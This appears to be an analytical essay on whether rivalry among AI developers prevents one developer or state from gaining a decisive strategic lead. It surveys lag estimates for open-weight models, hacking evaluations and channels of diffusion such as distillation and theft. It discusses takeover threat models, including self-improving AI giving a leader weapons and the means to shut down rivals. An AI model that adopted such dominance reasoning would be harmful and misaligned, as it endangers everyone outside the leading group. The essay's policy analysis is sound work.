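# Whether Competition Among AI Developers Prevents a Decisive Lead, and What the American Atomic Monopoly of 1945 to 1949 Shows

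## The claim that many developers prevent a decisive lead

More than a dozen companies, nearly all of them in the United States or China, build the large AI models behind chatbots and software agents. The best of these models are close to one another in ability, and several companies let anyone download theirs. Some writers argue that as long as many developers stay close together, none can become powerful enough to dominate the others. Other writers doubt that the developers will stay close. They expect AI to speed up its own development, and they think a developer that is slightly ahead when this happens could gain a permanent lead.

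The dispute matters for decisions such as how strictly governments should regulate AI companies and whether developers should stay free to publish their models. It also depends on a few terms that people often use loosely.

### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a technological or other lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He had in mind a holder able to set up a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale considers this too vague to apply and proposes a narrower test of whether the holder can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop. A holder could meet this test without conquering anyone.

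A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer runs a learning program over enormous amounts of data, and the program gradually sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights". Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Released models "cannot be recalled", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI.

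A follower's distance behind the leader can be measured in time or in capability. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach a level of capability that the leader has already reached. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two on the same date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures for both. On December 3, 2026, the best publicly available proprietary model scored 368 points on an index of model ability and the best open-weight model scored 337, a gap of 31 points. A proprietary model had reached the lower score 93 days earlier, so the lag was 93 days.

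The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in time stays the same, because the gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's rate of improvement over that time. If the leaders improved twice as fast and the followers stayed 93 days behind, the gap would grow to about 62 points.

### Who competes in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), are at the front, and their order changes often. In late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, revised its index of nine tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it back with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, and OpenAI's newest model scored between the two, according to Artificial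 Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The order is different on Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google held the top three places in the last week of November, and Meta's Muse Wonder tied for third, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site. SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines, two more American companies, appear lower down. According to the same source, such votes reflect users' taste more than a model's ability.

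The main Chinese developers are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM), and all four publish weights. Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu release models too. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, and the strongest American one is Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on December 1. Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also published weights for some of their models.

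### The multipolar argument

David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser on AI, set out the reassuring view in a post on X in August 2025. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), by the economist Tyler Cowen, reprinted it with approval. Sacks wrote that the leading models scored about the same, that companies kept overtaking one another with each release, and that models were becoming specialised instead of one becoming best at everything. He contrasted this with earlier forecasts that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" and no single dominant AI.

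A situation with several actors of comparable strength, none able to dominate the others, is multipolar. The argument that AI will stay that way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers have models of nearly equal ability.
2. Capability spreads from the leader to the followers faster than the leader can add to its lead.
3. So no developer gets far enough ahead to dominate the others.

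The evidence for the first premise is good, and it has held up since Sacks wrote. In the October tests by Artificial Analysis, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came first on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, where the best American model scored 63%.

The second premise is harder to establish. Sacks reasoned that companies could not keep leapfrogging each other if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off, meaning a sudden burst of self-improvement. His reasoning is sound for the period he was describing, but we cannot infer from it whether a take-off will come later, and Sacks allowed that the race "could change".

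Others who hold this view give reasons to expect the pattern to continue. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, Naam compares AI with social networks and operating systems, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the rest and one company ends up with most of the market. He finds no such loop at the AI companies so far, and no obvious lasting advantage for any country. Researchers at the oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describe a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models catch up with the frontier within months. They qualify this with "for now" because they think the outcome depends on a contest between firms that guard their best capabilities and others that try to copy them cheaply.

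Some of the support for multipolarity concerns markets more than world power, and an industry can have many sellers while one government holds a large military lead. In July 2026 Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" and presented competition as the way to stop the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, so they have a commercial interest in cheap and plentiful models. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, also foresees a multipolar AI industry, as more governments spend on defence technology and try to rely less on foreign suppliers. But its paper is about who supplies and buys AI, and it places the United States and China firmly in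 the lead at the frontier.

### The argument that a small lead can become decisive

The opposing argument is older. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better at designing machines, so that each generation could build a better one until humans were far behind. Bostrom asked in 2014 what would follow if one project got there first. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected the statements of later defenders and named their shared position the "dominance doctrine". It runs roughly as follows:

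1. AI systems come to do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. From then on, whoever has the best AI also improves fastest, so even a small lead grows.
3. A large enough lead in AI yields weapons and defences that rivals cannot answer.
4. The leader can then shut down rival programmes, by threat or by force, and make its position permanent.

The defenders whom Amadori and colleagues quote include influential people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* had many readers in the American government, wrote that after a rapid take-off "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a temporary lead could become durable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

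An early Anthropic document for investors came closer to making a dated forecast. It said that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. The later rounds of models are only beginning, so the forecast has not failed. But the frequent changes in the lead during 2026 do not yet suggest that it is coming true.

Both sides can accept that there are many capable developers today. They disagree about the second premise of each argument, which concerns whether followers will keep catching up once AI does most of the research. That depends heavily on the speed of the take-off. Pimpale notes that writers of Bostrom's generation often imagined a program going from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, which would leave every rival behind. Present methods depend on long training runs, which suggests a take-off of months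 or years, long enough that several projects could be taking off at the same time. Pimpale concludes that a decisive lead is less likely if the take-off is slow. Aschenbrenner's version of the argument for a decisive lead still holds for a take-off of that length if the leader makes enough progress during it.

### Four conditions for dominance

A lead in AI can end in dominance only if it is large enough and lasts long enough, and if its holder can use it and chooses to.

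The number of competitors affects how large a lead is and how long it lasts, since strong rivals stay close and quick followers soon catch up. The lead a developer needs depends on what it plans to do, because turning better AI into power over others takes time. Pimpale calls this the breakout time. An attack on computer networks needs little beyond computers, so a lead of a few months might be enough. A new weapon may need factories, rare materials and field tests, and a lead of several years could run out before it is ready. Rivals can also cut a lead short by sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states that believe a lead can be decisive to attack the leader's AI projects before it gains such a lead.

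Whether the leader can use its advantage is a separate question. An attacker risks retaliation, above all from countries with nuclear weapons. To avoid it, the attacker would have to prevent the victim's leaders from ordering a counterattack, destroy the weapons they would use, or protect itself from the damage. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines could deter an attack even if it had no AI companies. The usefulness of a lead therefore depends much more on other countries' arsenals than on how many developers are close behind.

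Bostrom distinguished having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale combines the two, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. Pimpale's example is a germ that kills 99% of humanity, an outcome a terrorist group might accept but a democracy would not. Bostrom's distinction is more useful for judging the claim about competition, because it allows for a holder that could dominate but chooses not to.

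Sacks's argument, then, addresses only the size and duration of a lead. If competition failed and one developer got far ahead, that developer would still not automatically dominate. A leader may also fail to dominate for reasons other than competition.

### Leads held by companies, states and coalitions

Who holds the lead also matters. Sacks counted five American companies, and competition among them limits what any one can do. A company also operates under a government that can regulate it, punish it or take it over. Pimpale argues that usually only states can hold a capability openly and threaten others with it. A company with a hidden drone swarm would have an advantage only until its government found out. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, is less sure that governments hold more power than companies. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with about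 $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, and the companies understand their systems better than regulators do.

A state has far fewer rivals than a company does. Competition among five equally strong American companies does not prevent the United States from gaining a decisive lead, and Aschenbrenner expects the US government to partly take over AI development and combine the companies' research. Segal describes the present world as bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's large chip clusters for training and running AI models, and China had 15%.

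Sacks's later statements show how much it matters whether the competitors are companies or countries, since he wants rivalry among companies but a lead for the United States. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a ranking for web programming. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race, although by the logic of the multipolar argument another near-peer was good news.

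Amodei and Aschenbrenner would give the lead to a coalition of democracies. As Amadori and colleagues describe the plan, the coalition would stay ahead, then use its position to press other countries into an agreement against the spread of the most dangerous AI. Amodei's opposition to a multipolar outcome has limits. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but its own statement called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei's fear, in the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, is that authoritarian governments will have more powerful models than America does. A coalition's lead lasts only as long as its members keep to a common policy.

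Both sides of the debate cite the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Those who expect the spread of technology to prevent a decisive lead point out that the Soviet Union caught up within about four years and that the United States never came to dominate the world. Those who fear a decisive lead reply that senior American officers proposed attacking the Soviet Union during the monopoly, and that American restraint may have done more than Soviet competition to prevent an attack.

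## How far followers are behind the leaders

Most estimates put followers in AI three to ten months behind the leaders, compared with about four years for the Soviet atomic bomb. These estimates usually compare the best open-weight model with the best closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, the estimates also show roughly how far China is behind the United States.

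### How a score becomes a lag

An evaluator gives many models the same tests and combines each model's results into a single score. The lag of open-weight models on a given date is the time since the release of the first closed model that scores at least as high as the best open-weight model available on that date.

By Raschka's count, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on September 1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, a lag of 64 days. No better open-weight model appeared during the next 29 days, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days.

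The lag behind the leaders grows by one day every day until a better follower appears, and then it drops. Followers therefore look closest when measured on the day of a release. On the day their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

These figures all give the time since the leaders were where the followers are now. They don't show how long the followers will need to reach today's best closed model, which nobody can know until they get there. If a leader makes a sudden jump, the measured lag does not change at first, because the jump does not alter the date on which the leaders passed the followers' present score.

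### Estimates for open-weight models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into a general index of ability. It also keeps an index of cyber ability, which mostly covers how well models write programs that exploit software flaws. Two government bodies run their own tests of models. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.

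Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted a trend to data on the length of tasks AI models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy, but the result is close to Epoch's. Another comparison, from 2026, used 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions are not publicly available.

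| Evaluator | Period or date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | General ability, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
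| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The gap has varied widely around these averages. It closed completely for part of 2024, when, by Epoch AI's rating, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reopened that September with OpenAI's release of o1-mini.

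Smaller models are further behind. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported. CAISI used its own selection of tests and found the model similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it comparable to a model released five months earlier. In a longer simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best model of its time.

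CAISI's results for individual benchmarks help explain this. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, they were 46% and 79%. When every good model scores above 90%, a test can no longer show how far apart the models are. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises the score more than general ability. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked tests on which the Chinese model did badly.

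To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a statistical method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each question j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit all the results, on a scale where a model has a 50% chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals its ability. It then compared the abilities with the models' release dates. Questions that every model solves do little to distinguish the best models, so the ranking at the top depends mostly on the hard questions.

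The comparison of 17 benchmarks is the clearest evidence that public tests make the lag look too short. It divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model passed each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such measurements, the lag was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

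Some of that difference may be an artefact of testing. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to part of one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which could have raised its scores there. But the lag in everyday work may be longer still, because the large American companies have more business customers and can learn what to improve from how those customers use the models, while benchmarks tend to cover the kinds of tasks that every developer trains on.

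Lags also differ by ability. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar to a December model in general ability but to a February model in hacking. Kimi K3, released in July, is a more extreme case. Until then, Americans had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 took first place in web programming, but in the same month British and American government testers found it far below the best American models at hacking.

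A statistical choice explains another part of the spread. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the closed one is not significantly better. It recalculates the scores many times from random redraws of its benchmark results, and the open model needs to come out ahead in only 5% of them. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, its estimate of the lag for early 2026 would be six months instead of four. Raschka's method makes no such allowance for chance, so his three-month estimate is stricter in this respect, although it comes from a different index and a later date.

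### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The evidence on whether the lag is growing or shrinking is mixed. AISI found a shorter lag on hacking than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag in general ability was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch's average rose from 3.5 to four months, but that rise is too small to be strong evidence of a trend. The earlier figure had a margin of error from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed its method in between, from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days.

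*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the lag moves in cycles. A leading company discovers something new and jumps ahead, and the others then work out how it did so. The report divides the history of large AI models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. In the era of models that reason at length before answering, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the present era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. The report concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

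Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the result depends on which model is used as the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5, from November 2025, although Anthropic had made its coding agent generally available that May. They also acknowledge that benchmarks don't capture everything. They prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

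In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave a more pessimistic estimate for China. It said Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This forecast is conditional, and the article gives no calculation for it. The article does cite an 18-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's main index. In September, Mozilla had found a gap of only three points between the best closed and open models on that index, but Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since then, so the two gaps are not comparable. Raschka's estimate of three months, much shorter than the forecast, used a different index from the same firm, made for comparisons over time. Nine months would be a smaller increase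 on hacking, where Epoch had already measured a lag of six to seven months in October.

Taken together, the measurements give a lag of months with no clear trend, although even a constant lag can hide a growing capability gap.

### The distance between the leading companies

The leading American companies are usually closer to one another than to the open-weight developers. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, a score of 156.2, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed 56 days earlier. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on April 8, a level that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had passed 62 days earlier. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.6 and was 153 days behind by the same measure. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the American companies is uncertain, but Kimi's lag is more than twice as long as that of Opus or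 Muse Spark.

A two-month lead is about as long as one release cycle. In the present era, OpenAI and Anthropic have between them released a new model every 51 days on average, according to Cloutier and colleagues. This helps explain why the leader has changed so often.

Released models show only part of the competition, however. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed what their internal models could do by publishing, within days of each other, refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This long-standing assumption in computer science concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of simple conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of values to choose. OpenAI published its refutation, produced by its AI, on October 26. Anthropic said that on October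 16 an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm for its refutation without human input.

The order of publication is a poor guide to who was ahead. Anthropic's model had the main idea ten days before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI's model may have found its own proof even earlier. By late October, both companies had models able to overturn a central assumption of the field. These dates don't establish the exact lag, since a model may be able to solve a problem for weeks before anyone asks it to. But the two results would have been unlikely to come so close together if one company had been a year ahead in this kind of mathematics.

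### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a company jumping ahead. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and on April 7, 2026 it gave access to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

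The seven-month figure is Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, not its lead over rivals. If leading models had kept improving at their earlier pace, they would have reached its level about seven months later. Rivals can beat the trend too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Mythos Preview, and Epoch put it about three months ahead of the trend.

GPT-5.5 at first seemed to have caught up entirely with Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it solved 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks in AISI's tests, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The attacker has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database,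 in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. When AISI tested the newer version, the model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Several older benchmarks did not show the difference because both models already scored close to the maximum.

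OpenAI reached the higher level with GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was on the market by mid-July, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted about three months at most. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos as very large leaps over the earlier trend, and says both companies restrict access to abilities of this kind.

Open-weight models took longer. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The gap was larger in a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser. The best models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

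Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. In October, Epoch AI placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, between mid-March and mid-April, so it had at best just reached the level of Mythos Preview. It was already a practical danger, because Epoch found that it could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch still saw no open model at Mythos Preview's level in August, so open-weight models lagged it by more than four months, and probably by six months or longer.

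All of this concerns writing attacks. Mythos Preview may never have had much of a lead in finding flaws, which is a different skill. Companies that used it reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on the search. Epoch AI notes a claim by the start-up AISLE that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws matter.

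### Models that developers have not released

Companies release a model some time after they finish it, and they never release some models. They may hold a model back for safety tests, for commercial reasons or to keep competitors from learning about it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that training of the Mythos family ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class for the general public.

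A lag based on released models is a lower bound on the distance to the true frontier, because an unreleased closed model may have reached a given score before any released model did. If Anthropic had an equally good model 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5.1, the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro in December would be 207 days instead of 93.

The same problem affects the capability gap. Raschka's 31 points separate Kimi K3.1 Pro from the best publicly available model, so his comparison leaves out the internal models that solved mathematics problems during the autumn. It also left out Mythos Preview during the two months when only selected organisations had access to it, although it was then the strongest hacking model known. Outsiders are most likely to underestimate a lead when a company has made a discovery it wants to keep secret.

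The public figures are a lower bound on the gap between a released open-weight model and the best closed model in existence, but not strictly on the gap between two developers, because followers also have unreleased models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights on July 27, so counting from the release of the weights makes Moonshot look 11 days slower than it was. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety tests than Moonshot and Z.ai do, the public figures still understate the American lead. For the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, the figures could be too high or too low.

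## How AI capability spreads, and what slows it

A lag of a few months is surprisingly short given how little computing power most followers have. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers can stay this close partly because they don't have to discover everything themselves.

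The case against a lasting lead depends largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread within months because they are software, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. The narrowing gap doesn't show how much of their progress Chinese developers took from American companies and how much they worked out on their own. The difference matters for the future because leaders can block some channels of diffusion but not others.

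### Knowing that something is possible

When a company announces a new capability, its competitors learn that day that it is achievable, and often roughly which approach to try. This spares them the risk of spending a year on an approach that never works. They still have to work out the method and pay for the training.

The best-known example is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. OpenAI showed that o1's scores rose with the time it spent thinking and with the amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. But it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In February 2025 R1 was only five points behind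 the top American models on Arena, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1. Since two companies built such models at about the same time without OpenAI's method, knowing that it could be done was probably a large part of solving the problem.

However, DeepSeek may have benefited from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which would have made the outputs less useful, but outsiders can't tell how much they helped.

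### Published methods

DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method, so any developer with enough compute could train a reasoning model without repeating DeepSeek's experiments. A paper describing such a method can save months of work, but it usually leaves out the training data, the failed attempts and many of the small engineering decisions that keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing.

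The leading American companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size or training method. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 then led Epoch AI's index of general ability for about a year, longer than any model since. OpenAI also kept o1's method secret, but o1 led for only a little over three months. One likely reason is that by late 2024 more companies had the skill and compute to work out a method themselves. If so, secrecy protects a lead for less time when there are more capable competitors.

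Publishing research does less to help followers catch up than one might expect, because OpenAI and Anthropic can also read DeepSeek's papers and can apply a good idea with far more compute. In July 2026 the Chinese government accused American developers of using Chinese examples to train their models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

### Open weights

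Published weights spread as fast as people can download them. The recipient gets all of the model's capabilities without paying for its training, and can train it further for a special purpose. Without the training data and code, though, the recipient can't easily build the next model and has to wait until someone publishes a better one.

Developers of the strongest models keep the weights private, so open weights mostly spread capability from companies just behind the leaders to everyone further back, such as start-ups, universities and governments without a large AI developer of their own. They also help followers learn from one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, closely followed the design of DeepSeek's V3. Open weights do much less to help either company learn what Anthropic knows.

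### Distillation

A company that keeps its weights private still sells its model's answers, and a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In the simplest case, the follower collects many of the stronger model's responses and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most valuable material is the reasoning that the stronger model writes out before it answers, according to Anthropic in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The follower can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work or write practice tasks.

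Distillation can start as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

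The reported numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic named seven Chinese companies, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, and 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

These are Anthropic's own counts, and they are weak evidence of how much the Chinese models gained, because an exchange can be one short answer or a long piece of work, and some of the traffic had purposes other than collecting training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Besides training its models on Claude's answers, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and to do research on model design.

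Distillation has limits. Developers first pretrain a model, which gives it its basic abilities and takes enormous amounts of compute, and then refine it in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mainly helps with post-training. A follower still needs a strong pretrained model of its own. A model that learns only by imitating another will also tend to remain less capable than the original, and followers may be unable to distil the best models. Anthropic said that Z.ai first tried to extract hacking ability from Claude Fable, gave up because the defences were too strong, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6.

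### Staff and theft

Employees who change companies carry knowledge that nobody has written down, including which approaches failed. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors for a new AI division, and in April 2026 its Muse Spark model was about two months behind the leaders. Meta also had a lot of compute, so the hiring doesn't fully explain its progress.

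The spread of know-how through researchers who move is harder to measure between countries. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. A researcher who returns to China can bring know-how, but not the chips, data or model.

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have everything that open weights provide, and could also take models the developer had never released. Theft could remove a hidden lead more suddenly than any other channel. The thief would still need compute to run the model and skilled people to build its successor. The lag would fall to almost nothing on the day of the theft, then grow again if the leader kept improving.

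The public evidence on theft is thin. The Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The case concerned Google's chips and data-centre software, not a model's weights. Weights have leaked in other ways, as in 2023, when someone posted Meta's first Llama model online within about a week of its release to selected researchers. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none.

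### Unequal compute

None of these channels supplies chips. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The table gives its estimates for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They include compute used for research, training and serving customers. The last column divides each estimate by the world total of about 15 million H100 equivalents, from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

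| Developer | Compute in use (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range (million) | Approximate share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 12% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 7% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

The order may have changed since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

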